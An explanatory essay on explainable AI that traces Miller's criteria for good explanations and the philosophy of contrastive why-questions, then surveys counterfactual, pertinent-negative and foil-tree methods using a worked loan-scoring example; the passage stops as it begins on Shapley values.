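# Miller's criteria for good explanations, applied to machine-learning models

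## What are Miller's criteria, and where do they come from?

Miller's criteria are properties that make an explanation satisfying to the person who receives it. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, use them as a guide to what information a system should give its users. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, drew them from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in a survey that first circulated in 2017. In the version many people now encounter, good explanations are contrastive, selected, social, focused on the abnormal, and true. Miller himself reported four findings, but this longer list comes from Christoph Molnar, a statistician who condensed the survey for an early edition of his handbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

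### Models and their predictions

A predictive model is a rule that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns an output, called a prediction. For example, a model might take a house's size and location and predict its price. When a model labels photographs as wolves or dogs, each label is also called a prediction, even though it isn't about the future. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases, such as earlier house sales, instead of a person writing it by hand.

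Take a lender that scores loan applications on four features:

score = 4 × income − 6 × missed payments − 2 × existing loans + 1 × years at address

Income counts in tens of thousands, and the lender approves any application that scores 10 or more.

| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Existing loans | Years at address | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | refusal |
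| Ben | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 12 | approval |
| Average applicant | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 18 | above the threshold |

This rule is a convenient example because anyone can read it. Many real models combine their features in ways nobody can follow by inspection, so people want something in place of the rule.

People still want an explanation when a model predicts accurately. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Molnar's handbook, describes a classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data, so nobody could have found either one from the accuracy figures.

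Finding such faults falls under the first of the aims in *Goals of Interpretability*, a later chapter of the same book: people want to improve a model, to justify it or its predictions to somebody, or to learn something from it. One case there concerns a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Asthma in fact raises the risk. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, the data contained nothing about the treatment, and so asthma came out looking protective. Researchers caught the error only because they could interpret the model. (An explanation that cited asthma for one of these low-risk predictions would have been correct about the model and wrong about medicine. The two are easy to run together.)

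Justification matters to people less involved in building the model. Officials who receive a forecast of unusually low water supply may want to see what produced it before they issue drought plans, and an applicant like Ana needs some explanation of why she was refused before she can contest the decision. Those who want to learn from a model are mostly scientists, who may want to know how fertilizer affects almond yields and not just what next year's yield will be, but a marketing team may also want to learn why customers leave.

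An engineer looking for a bug may want to know everything that went into a prediction, while Ana has one refusal to deal with and no interest in the rest of the model. Miller's work is about people in Ana's position.

### What counts as an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) adopts philosophers' definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He borrows Sylvain Bromberger's analysis of a why-question as a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. Someone who asks "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" presupposes that the answer to "Did the lender refuse Ana?" is yes, and that presupposition is what needs explaining.

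Miller separates why-questions from two easier kinds by the reasoning that each requires. Answering a what-question ("What happened?") may require inferring unobserved events from observed ones. Answering a how-question requires identifying the set of causes whose removal would have prevented the event. Answering a why-question requires imagining that events had not happened and simulating others that never took place. Molnar applies the distinction less strictly and treats "How was my loan rejected?" as a reworded why-question, which is probably how most applicants would mean it.

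The question "why?" is ambiguous. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes "how come?" from "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while people made ball bearings round so that they would roll. Ana's question can be answered in both senses. Her score fell below the threshold, which answers "how come?", and the lender presumably has a threshold to avoid bad debts, which answers "what for?". An applicant who asks for one and gets the other will feel that her question hasn't been answered.

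Miller distinguishes three senses of "explanation": a cognitive process, a product and a social process. In the cognitive process, somebody works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. They do this by abduction, which means inferring from a surprising fact the hypothesis that would best account for it. The product is the result of this process, for instance a sentence in a letter to Ana. In the social process, an explainer (the person or system that gives the explanation) transfers knowledge to an explainee (the person who receives it), usually so that the explainee knows enough to understand the causes. If an analyst at the lender works out the causes and writes them down correctly but Ana cannot follow the letter, the social process has still failed.

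Miller distinguishes explanation from causal attribution, which means finding the causes of an event. Extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is causal attribution. A user might build an explanation from the chain, but Miller denies that displaying it amounts to giving one, and he doubts that lay users could interpret it however it was presented. He adds that much work in explainable AI stops at attribution, which is in many cases the easiest part because a program can access the causes of a model's output inside the model. An explainer must still choose one or a few causes out of many, a step called causal selection, and then communicate them to the user.

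A justification, by contrast, gives reasons why a decision is good, without necessarily describing how it was reached. If the lender writes to Ana that its scoring system has halved defaults, that may justify its policy, but she doesn't learn what in her application led to the refusal.

Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. *Interpretability*, a chapter in the second edition of Molnar's book, credits this definition to Miller, who took it from Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. An observer can gain that understanding from an explanation given after the decision or from a model simple enough to read, like the lender's rule. Molnar reserves "explanation" for individual predictions. In the third edition, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* describes an explanation as relating the feature values of a case to the model's prediction in a way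 people can understand. This is narrower than Miller's notion because it leaves out the question and the person who asks it.

### The survey and the complaint behind it

Miller went through more than 250 publications on explanation from social science venues and presented a smaller number, chosen for how current and relevant they were. He restricted himself to what he calls everyday explanation, which covers why a particular event, property or decision came about, rather than the general relationships that scientific explanations deal with. An everyday question would be "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" rather than "What makes people default on loans?" He chose this focus because earlier work on AI had suggested that users lose trust when they cannot understand particular behaviour or decisions, not when they lack a general theory of the system.

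Miller also complained that most people who built explanatory systems relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, although philosophers had studied the subject for millennia and psychologists for decades. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) made the same complaint in *Explainable AI*, drawing on Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames bad software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller and his colleagues argue that the people who understand a decision-making model best are badly placed to judge what would help somebody who does not understand it.

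To test the charge, they scanned the reading list of the workshop to which they were submitting the paper. It held 23 articles sent in by members of the field. They set one aside because it was itself a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the remaining 22 to be about explainable AI. Eleven of the 17 cited no research on how humans explain, four cited some, and one derived its algorithm from such research. They could not classify the last one. (They write that four articles in total drew on social science, but their table adds up to five.) They also checked whether each article had evaluated its method with data from studies of human behaviour. Four had, ten had not, and the question did not apply to the other three, which were reviews or position papers.

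This is thin evidence, and Miller and colleagues call it merely illustrative. The scoring also measured citation more than concern for users. They point out that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, whose work on explaining classifiers they call remarkable, got a zero for social science despite running a series of experiments with people on how users judge explanations. The scan does support the modest claim that in May 2017 a reading list assembled by the field contained little of the existing research on explanation. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which was inspired by Miller's work, surveyed the literature again and still found that interpretability methods often lacked recurring features of human explanation.

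### The four findings

Miller draws four major findings from the survey, and thought most people working in AI were unaware of them:

1. Explanations are *contrastive*. People do not simply ask why an event P happened. They ask why P happened instead of some other event Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the one that did not the foil.
2. Explanations are *selected*, and "in a biased manner". People rarely if ever expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a number that may be infinite and treat those as *the* explanation, and certain cognitive biases influence the choice.
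3. "Probabilities probably don't matter." Truth and likelihood are important, Miller grants, but an explainer does better to cite causes than to cite probabilities or statistical relationships. The likeliest explanation is not always the best one for the person who asked, and a statistical generalization leaves people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation of the generalization comes with it.
4. Explanations are *social*. They transfer knowledge as part of a conversation or other interaction, and so they depend on what the explainer believes that the explainee believes. The exchange need not be in words.

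(Shortly afterwards he refers to "these three points", which may be a leftover from a version with fewer.)

Miller's third finding is about what to put into an explanation. He still cares whether the explanation is likely to be right, though the finding's wording could suggest otherwise. Telling Ana that most people with her profile get refused gives her a statistic, and she will want to know what about the profile causes the refusals.

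In Miller's view, all four criteria reflect the idea that an explanation depends on context and is more than a list of causes. An event has many causes, but the explainee cares about only a few of them. The explainer selects from those few, and the two may then argue about the explanation.

All four findings are about what people do, so Miller needs a further argument to turn them into advice about what machines should do. He relies partly on Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who argue that people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. He also contends that the biases and social expectations people bring to explanation can improve their dealings with a system that explains itself. This is plausible, and Miller claims only that human explanation is a good place to start. But studies of people explaining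 things to other people cannot show that the same habits serve the users of a loan model. The second finding, for example, describes a bias, and the fact that people have a bias is not enough reason to build it into software. Miller even allows that, if the purpose is to win trust, a system might do better to offer a less likely explanation that convinces people than a more likely one that doesn't. Ana's purpose would be to understand the decision, and Miller notes that trust and understanding can diverge as goals.

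### From four findings to Molnar's seven

Abnormality is not one of Miller's four main findings. He discusses it later in his survey, as part of the detail behind the second finding, where he reports that people choosing among several causes tend to pick the unusual one. He also notes that people mostly ask for explanations when something strikes them as unexpected. An unexpected event need not have an unusual cause, since Ana may be surprised by a refusal that has entirely ordinary causes.

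Molnar condensed the survey in the chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, which makes abnormality a separate entry and adds several more. All seven entries have some basis in Miller's work, some more than others.

| Molnar's entry | Its place in Miller's work |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | First finding |
| Selected | Second finding |
| Social | Fourth finding |
| Focused on the abnormal | A rule for selecting causes |
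| Truthful | A concession within the third finding |
| Consistent with prior beliefs | A standard by which people judge explanations |
| General and probable | Generality is a standard by which people judge explanations; "probable" sits awkwardly with the third finding |

Molnar's list has no entry for Miller's claim that probabilities probably don't matter. The closest is the last entry, whose title suggests that they do matter, although its text is nearly all about generality, meaning how many cases an explanation covers. Miller never lists truth as a finding. Molnar does list it, but immediately says that it is not the most important factor. In his judgement, an explanation's fidelity (how accurately it describes what the model does) matters less to people than its selectivity, its contrast and its social side. Miller and Molnar are therefore both weak sources for the view that a good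 explanation must be true.

Two of the seven criteria conflict, because an abnormal cause is rare by definition and a general cause covers many cases. Molnar acknowledges the contradiction and says that an abnormal cause, where there is one, takes priority over a general one. He also tells readers to ignore the list if they are debugging a model or are legally required to name every factor.

The book that made the chapter familiar no longer lists it under its old title in the table of contents. It was chapter 2.6 in an edition before the second, and the second edition still had a section on what people regard as a good explanation. Molnar (2025) reorganized the introductory part to make it leaner for the third and current edition, last updated on 13 March 2025.

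The third edition's chapter on evaluation does list properties for judging individual explanations, but Molnar takes that list from Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec. Its nine entries include fidelity, stability (similar cases should get similar explanations) and certainty (the explanation should reflect how sure the model is), and most of them concern the relation between an explanation and a model. Only comprehensibility is directly about the explainee, and *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* calls it "the elephant in the room", extremely important and difficult to define or measure. "Consistency" means agreement with what the explainee already believes in the older list, but in the newer one it means that two models trained on the same task, with similar predictions, get similar explanations.

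## What does it mean to explain why one thing happened rather than another?

Miller took his first finding, that explanations are contrastive, from a debate among philosophers going back to the 1970s. Its best-known example concerns the bank robber Willie Sutton. In the version Alan Garfinkel published in 1981, a priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "Because that is where the money is." In the retelling in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018), Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other establishments, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a morally good life. Sutton's answer does little to answer the priest's question, since honest people also knew that banks held money.

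Both men were talking about the same fact, but they differed over the foil, the alternative that did not happen. That difference turned a good answer into a joke. Miller gives another example. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been just as good a reason to do that.

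Bas van Fraassen concluded from examples of this kind that a why-question has no definite answer until somebody supplies a contrast class, meaning the set of alternatives that did not happen. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam, and not Satan, ate it. Hunger answers the first question but not the second, and it answers the third only if Satan wasn't hungry.

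The philosopher Germund Hesslow compared objects, whereas van Fraassen compared outcomes. In Hesslow's account, asking why an object has some property means comparing it with other objects that lack the property, and a good explanation cites a cause that sets the object apart from them. Ana, for example, has three existing loans and two missed payments. Her loans set her apart from applicants who have the same missed payments but no loans, while her missed payments set her apart from applicants who also have three loans but have always paid on time.

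### The Difference Condition

In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton tried to state what the answer to such a question must contain. His main example is paresis, a disease of the brain that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith contracted paresis and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If Jones also had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the difference, even though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

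Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q (the foil) must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Lipton modelled this rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares two cases that share every possible cause but one. If the effect occurs only where that one is present, the experimenter may infer that it is a cause. Both methods start with an effect and a foil and look for an earlier difference, but Lipton uses that difference to choose among causes rather than to discover them.

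David Lewis had proposed a rival rule, which is to cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil if the foil had occurred. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, but his wish to be among good friends does not, because he had good friends in both places. Lipton objects that Lewis's rule gives the wrong result if Oxford had also invited him. The Monash invitation would then not explain his choice, yet it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. The Difference Condition excludes the Monash invitation in this case because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

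Lipton also thought that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with "a largely similar history, against which the differences stand out", in a passage Miller quotes. We would learn little by asking why the lender refused Ana while a bank abroad approved credit for a shipping company, because nearly everything about the two cases differs.

Miller's own running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. These are three of the five features in his table (the others are stingers and compound eyes):

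| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A user asks why the program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. That satisfies the Difference Condition, as would citing the number of eyes or wings. Of these three features, only the number of eyes distinguishes a beetle from a fly, since both have six legs and two wings, and only the number of wings distinguishes a bee from a fly. Later in the dialogue, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. With an octopus as the foil, the number of legs explains nothing, and the program has to answer that its function is to classify only arthropods.

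The table shows how the animals differ, but Lipton requires a difference that is also a cause of the fact. Suppose the program recognized spiders by the webs in the background, much as Molnar's classifier recognized wolves by the snow. "It has eight legs" would be true of the animal and would distinguish it from a beetle, but it would not explain the label.

The loan rule raises a problem that the spider example does not. Ana scored 3 and Ben scored 12, with 10 needed for approval. They have the same income and the same number of missed payments, so neither feature explains why the lender refused her and approved him, even though the missed payments took twice as many points off Ana's score as her loans did. They differ only in that Ana has three loans and Ben has none, and that she has lived at her address for five years and he has lived at his for eight. With no loans but the same five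 years, she would have scored 9. With eight years but the same loans, she would have scored 6. Both differences are needed to explain why he was approved and she was not, so an answer that cited only the loans would mislead her.

Lipton admits that his model doesn't settle what an explanation requires when there are several differences, or when some of them work against the others. He also notes that it doesn't define a counterpart. Cambridge, for example, also failed to invite Lewis, but that absence has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford. Another gap he lists concerns foils with no actual case behind them. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer where the temperature stayed the same.

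That last gap affects most people who are refused, since they would usually compare the refusal with the approval they didn't get, not with somebody else's application. This comparison requires what Lipton calls a backward counterfactual, a claim about what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different. Such claims are vague. If the lender had approved Ana, her income might have been higher, or she might have missed fewer payments. Comparing Ana with Ben removes much of the vagueness because it holds fixed whatever the two applicants share, even if Ana doesn't know what that is.

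Lipton sees this as one of the main reasons for asking contrastive questions at all. He borrows an example in which a peasant blames a famine in India on the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock enough food. If the foil is India in other years, the comparison holds the lack of reserves fixed and leaves the drought. If it is other countries that had the same drought, the lack of reserves is left. He also imagines a car that belches black smoke and a godlike informant who supplies a complete explanation of the smoke. Many of the causes on the list would also be causes of the car's normal running, and an owner who removed one of those might only stop the engine. The owner would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally. (The normal case often serves as the foil when nobody names one.)

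### Kinds of contrast

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sort questions by where the contrast lies. Miller reproduces their four types, here with a loan question for each:

| Type | General form | Loan question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does object a have property P? | Why did the lender refuse Ana? |
| P-contrast | Why does a have property P rather than property Q? | Why did the lender refuse Ana rather than approve her? |
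| O-contrast | Why does a have property P while object b has property Q? | Why did the lender refuse Ana but approve Ben? |
| T-contrast | Why does a have property P now but property Q at another time? | Why did the lender refuse Ana this year when it approved her two years ago? |

Explaining a T-contrast in a predictive model's decisions requires checking whether the model has changed, as well as the person's record. Ana's record may have changed in two years, but the lender may also have fitted a new rule, which an explainer who looked only at her record would miss.

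The same question can also come from different motives. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, distinguish foils that the asker expected from foils that the asker would have preferred. In 2006, 61% of Belgians of working age had jobs. Someone who expected Belgium to be typical might ask why the figure was not 64.4%, the European average. Someone who wanted it to be higher might ask why it was not 70%, the European Union's target, or why it was below the Netherlands' 74.3%. People who ask about an expected foil want to know where their reasoning went wrong, while people who ask about a preferred one want a cause they can act on.

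Weber and Van Bouwel illustrate the practical motive with two invented cities. Koch City and Miasma City both suffer cholera outbreaks after heavy rain, until one wet summer when only Miasma City does. Koch City had built a sewage system since the last outbreak, and Miasma City had none. The rain is a cause of the outbreak, but it fell on both cities, so it can't explain why only one had cholera. The sewers explain the difference, and Miasma City could build some. Weber and Van Bouwel require an answer to a question with an ideal foil to cite something that can be manipulated and is causally relevant to the contrast.

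Ana might ask "Why did you refuse me?" because the refusal surprised her or because she wants a loan by next month, and her question doesn't show which. If she is surprised, the explanation should include her short time at her address. If she wants a loan by next month, that fact is nearly useless to her, and it is more useful to mention the loans she could pay off.

Weber and Van Bouwel also describe comparative questions, such as why John and Peter *both* stole something. Answering one means finding what the two cases have in common. If the lender refused Ana and her sister, and their mother asked why it had refused them both, the Difference Condition would not suit her question.

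### Does every why-question have a foil?

Miller's first finding commits him to contrastivism, the view that every why-question has a foil. The case for this view rests on examples like Sutton's and Adam's, where the question seems to have no definite answer until someone names a foil. Miller adds that surprise prompts most of these questions, so the event the asker expected can serve as the foil.

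Gijsbers points out that examples cannot prove a claim about all explanations. An opponent can also reinterpret the examples by insisting that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks and that the priest wanted to know something more. The examples do show that the foil often determines whether an answer is useful to the person who asked, which is enough for someone designing explanations.

Van Bouwel and Weber reject contrastivism. As Miller reports their view, people ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes leading up to it. Gijsbers discusses a similar objection by Paul Humphreys, who held that one can ask why a piece of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. A contrastivist can reply that the foil is every other colour. Gijsbers therefore imagines someone who asks why there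 is a green flame here and rejects every foil the contrastivist offers. The contrastivist can then only suggest "rather than there not being a green flame here". David-Hillel Ruben called phrases like that "a tedious pleonasm", and he seems to be right. A foil that rules nothing out doesn't help the explainer choose what to say, so adding one makes the question contrastive only in form.

Someone who wants an event explained without comparing it to any alternative (a "foil") is asking for everything that made a difference to it. Gijsbers argues that nobody could supply that, because the causal history of any event is too long and too much of it is unknown. An unbroken chain of causes is easier to supply, but it may not help. Gijsbers borrows an example from Gerhard Schurz in which a man at his office window sees his colleague Peter fall past the third floor. Somebody explains that Peter was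 falling past the fifth floor a second earlier, and adds the law of gravity. This chain has no gap, but the man is as puzzled as before because he wanted to know why Peter wasn't safely inside.

The lender's rule is unusual because its plain-fact question has a complete answer, at least as far as the model is concerned. Ana's four features, the formula and the threshold fully explain the refusal, and they fit on two lines. For a large model, the complete answer would be the whole computation, which people could not follow in the first place.

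Other philosophers have tried to reduce contrastive explanation to ordinary explanation. Dennis Temple held that explaining "P rather than Q" amounts to explaining "P and not Q", one part at a time. Ruben's first version added that P's happening prevented Q. On either account, one must still explain P, and the foil, Q, adds something more to explain.

Lipton objects to any account that requires P to exclude Q. We can explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, though no one supposes that Smith's illness protected Jones. This is a problem for Ruben's early version but not for Temple's conjunction as Gijsbers states it, which does not require P to exclude Q. Another of Lipton's arguments challenges both. He went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was on elsewhere. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain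 why he saw *Jumpers* at all, since it does not explain why he went out. If explaining the contrast included explaining the fact, the contrast could never be easier to explain than the fact.

John Carroll, who held the same view as Temple, later replied that the preference does explain the trip to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers answers with the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that putting his hand in a fire would hurt more. This may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but it hardly explains why he is stabbing himself. The same is true of the loan rule. Ana's three loans and five years at her address explain why the lender refused her and approved Ben, but they do not explain the refusal on their own. An applicant who matched her on both, but had an average income and the average number of missed payments, which is one, would score 13 and get the loan.

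Lipton's argument rules out any reduction that requires a full explanation of P. It does not rule out Christopher Hitchcock's reduction, which treats explaining "P rather than Q" as explaining P *given that* one of the two happened. If we take it as given that Lipton went to one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain which one he saw. The argument also does not show that plain facts have no explanations, and Gijsbers reports that Lipton remained agnostic about that.

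Gijsbers concludes that a contrastive explanation is part of a full one, and that the two camps still disagree about which of these to call an "explanation". This is convincing for foils that exclude the fact, such as approving Ana. Gijsbers sets aside comparisons like the one between Smith and Jones because he thinks they are very different, whereas Lipton treats Jones as a stand-in for a Smith who stayed healthy. It therefore remains open whether asking about Ben is really a way of asking about Ana.

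### How people work out an unstated foil

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people explain by contrast without being told to. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon (2017) asked people who were learning new categories to explain why an item belonged to one of them. According to Besch and Gerstenberg's *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), the explanations implicitly referred to an alternative category, and this unstated foil affected how well participants learned the categories and applied what they had learned. The task resembles Miller's spider and beetle example. Its alternatives were readily available, so it is weaker evidence about questions in general.

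Besch and Gerstenberg studied how someone who hears a bare "why?" decides which foil the asker means. They wrote 15 short vignettes, three variations on each of five scenarios, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. In one variation of it, Frank wants cooler air, which the air conditioning would provide but an open window would not.

Each participant read all 15 vignettes and chose among three options every time, but four groups of about 50 answered different questions:

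- One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and picked the contrast that the asker had in mind.
- The prior-expectation group had not been told what Sally did, and picked what could happen next.
- The closeness group learned that she had opened the window and picked the alternative closest to that.
- The hindsight group also learned what she had done, and picked what could have happened instead.

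Besch and Gerstenberg then checked how well the last three groups' choices predicted the foils the first group picked. Hindsight expectation accounted for 67% of the variation, closeness for 37% and prior expectation for 33%. All three together accounted for 72%, so closeness and prior expectation added little to hindsight expectation. When the researchers analysed individual choices instead of percentages, prior expectation predicted them less well than assuming all three options were equally likely.

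Their explanation is that people learn something from the outcome. Before anyone acts, Frank looks like a person who might do something about the heat. Once Sally has opened the window, it seems likely that she is hot too or wants to do Frank a favour, and the natural foil becomes Sally turning on the air conditioning. This refines Miller's account of the foil as the event the asker expected, since what people expected beforehand was a poor guide to the foil. Miller also suggested, following Lipton, that people might find the foil by looking for an event with a history similar to the fact's. The closeness result doesn't test that idea, because participants judged how similar the outcomes were, not their histories.

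The ranking is less secure than it looks from the gap in the numbers. The prior-expectation and hindsight choices correlated at .86, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Asking "What could have happened instead?" is also almost the same as asking for the foil, so it would be odd if the answers had not predicted foil choices well. Besch and Gerstenberg acknowledge that they used few scenarios and gave participants the foils to choose from, and that written questions lack the spoken stress on a word that often reveals the foil. They also told participants to assume that the asker knew everything they knew about the scene, which a lender could not assume about Ana.

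The same study gave the vignettes to four language models, sampling each of the four questions 50 times per vignette. The most common foil choice matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing among three options would match about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing, and stronger models have appeared since. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. For GPT-5.2 and Llama, the hindsight answers were related to the foil choices, but none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's individual choices better than chance. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may need to state the foil themselves. A program could also ask for the foil.

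## How can a model's prediction be explained by contrast?

Once the foil is specified, a program still has to find what made the difference. Some methods alter Ana's application until the lender's rule approves it. Others leave it unchanged and compare it with applications that did better. These methods can give different answers even for a rule as simple as the lender's, mostly because each depends on choices that Ana never sees.

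### Changing the application until the lender approves it

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted organizations to give one with every automated decision, favourable or not. Their standard example tells an applicant that she was denied a loan because her income was £30,000, and that she would have got it with £45,000. Here the foil is an outcome, the loan offer, while the counterfactual is a change to an input, the higher income. Wachter and colleagues hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A company can provide these explanations without revealing how its model works.

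To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real record, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output the person wants, which for Ana is 10. The first term penalizes altered records that miss the target, and the second, the distance d, penalizes those that are far from the real record. The program raises λ in steps, increasing the penalty for missing the target, until the altered record scores close enough to y′. This is much like training a model, except that the search adjusts the data instead of the model.

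Ana needs seven more points, and she could have got them in several ways:

| Change to Ana's application | New score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 15 | approval |
| Income of 60,000 | 11 | approval |
| One missed payment fewer and one loan fewer | 11 | approval |
| Twelve years at her address | 10 | approval |
| No existing loans | 9 | refusal |
| No existing loans and one more year at her address | 10 | approval |

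Which change is smallest depends on d. Suppose d adds up the changes, with income measured in tens of thousands. The nearest approved version of Ana then has one fewer missed payment and an income of 42,500, at a distance of 1.25. Measuring income in thousands instead changes nothing about Ana or the lender, but it puts that version at a distance of 3.5, so removing both missed payments is nearer, at a distance of 2.

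Wachter and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values and the median. The units cancel, and a change costs less in a feature that varies a lot. They add up the changes without squaring them, which favours altering a few features and leaving the rest alone, so the explanation stays short. (The formula breaks down if more than half of the applicants share one value, such as no missed payments, because the median absolute deviation is then zero.)

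Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search with ordinary squared distance changed race to −1, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. When they restricted race to those two values, the search changed the grade average to 8.4. With the weighted distance, it left the grade average alone and raised the exam score to 34.9.

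For both black students in the example, the final counterfactuals changed their race to white, which showed that the network's output depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant to a decision, because a counterfactual describes only some of what the output depends on. Similarly, Ana's loans took six points off her score, but a list of single changes that would win approval would omit them, because clearing them would not have been enough.

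### What is missing from the input

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, explain a classification by what the input lacks as well as what it contains. They call a feature a pertinent negative if it must be absent for the classification to stand. A pertinent positive is a part of the input that would be enough for the classification by itself. They give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For a handwritten 3, one pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, because adding it would have turned the digit into a 5.

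Their program looks for the addition δ to an input x that minimizes

c · f(δ) + β Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ ‖(x + δ) − AE(x + δ)‖²

The function f is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It falls as another class overtakes the original, but not below a set limit. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual examples badly, so the last term is large when the altered input looks unrealistic. The Dhurandhar team omitted that term for procurement invoices, because they judged every permitted combination of values to be reasonable, and for brain scans, because they had too few examples to train an autoencoder.

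The method needs a value that counts as "absent". Black pixels work well enough for digits. On a loan form the obvious choice is zero, but a form full of zeros scores 0 and the lender would refuse it, so nothing in Ana's record is needed to justify her refusal, and her pertinent positive is empty. Also, the search for pertinent negatives can only add to the input. It could find that she lacked income or years at her address, but not that she had missed too many payments.

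The user also does not choose the foil, because the search stops at whichever class is easiest to reach. Someone who wants to know why the program read a digit as a 3 rather than an 8 may get an answer that contrasts 3 with 5 instead.

### Rules that separate the fact from the foil

In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (2018), van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues start from a foil that the user can name. Their program collects or generates a set of cases, gives more weight to those similar to the case being explained, and labels each with the model's own prediction. It then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to distinguish the foil from every other class. The tree is a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that imitates a complex one, and it imitates the original only for cases close to the one being explained.

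The case ends up at one of the tree's end points, called leaves. The program finds the closest leaf at which the tree predicts the foil, measuring distance by the number of questions between the two leaves, and discards every question they share. The remaining questions form the explanation. Suppose the first question in a tree built around Ana is about missed payments and the next, for people with two, is whether they earn at least 57,500. Her leaf and the nearest approval leaf differ only on the second question, so the explanation would be that approval required an income of 57,500 or more.

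Across three standard data sets and four kinds of model, the explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, compared with 4 to 13 features in a full list. The trees agreed well with the models they imitated, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on average. For three of the four models on the diabetes data, the tree sometimes found no difference between fact and foil, so it could not provide an explanation. The tests also didn't address how to find out which foil a person has in mind, because van der Waa and colleagues always used the second most likely class, which was the only possible foil in the two-class diabetes data.

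The closest leaf may also cover only a few cases or misclassify many of those it covers, and the explanation, though short, would then be unreliable. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest favouring more accurate leaves even if they are further away, although this makes explanations longer.

### Comparing the applicant with other people

Ana may prefer a comparison with real people. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Many attribution methods use Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the features are the members and the prediction is the winnings.

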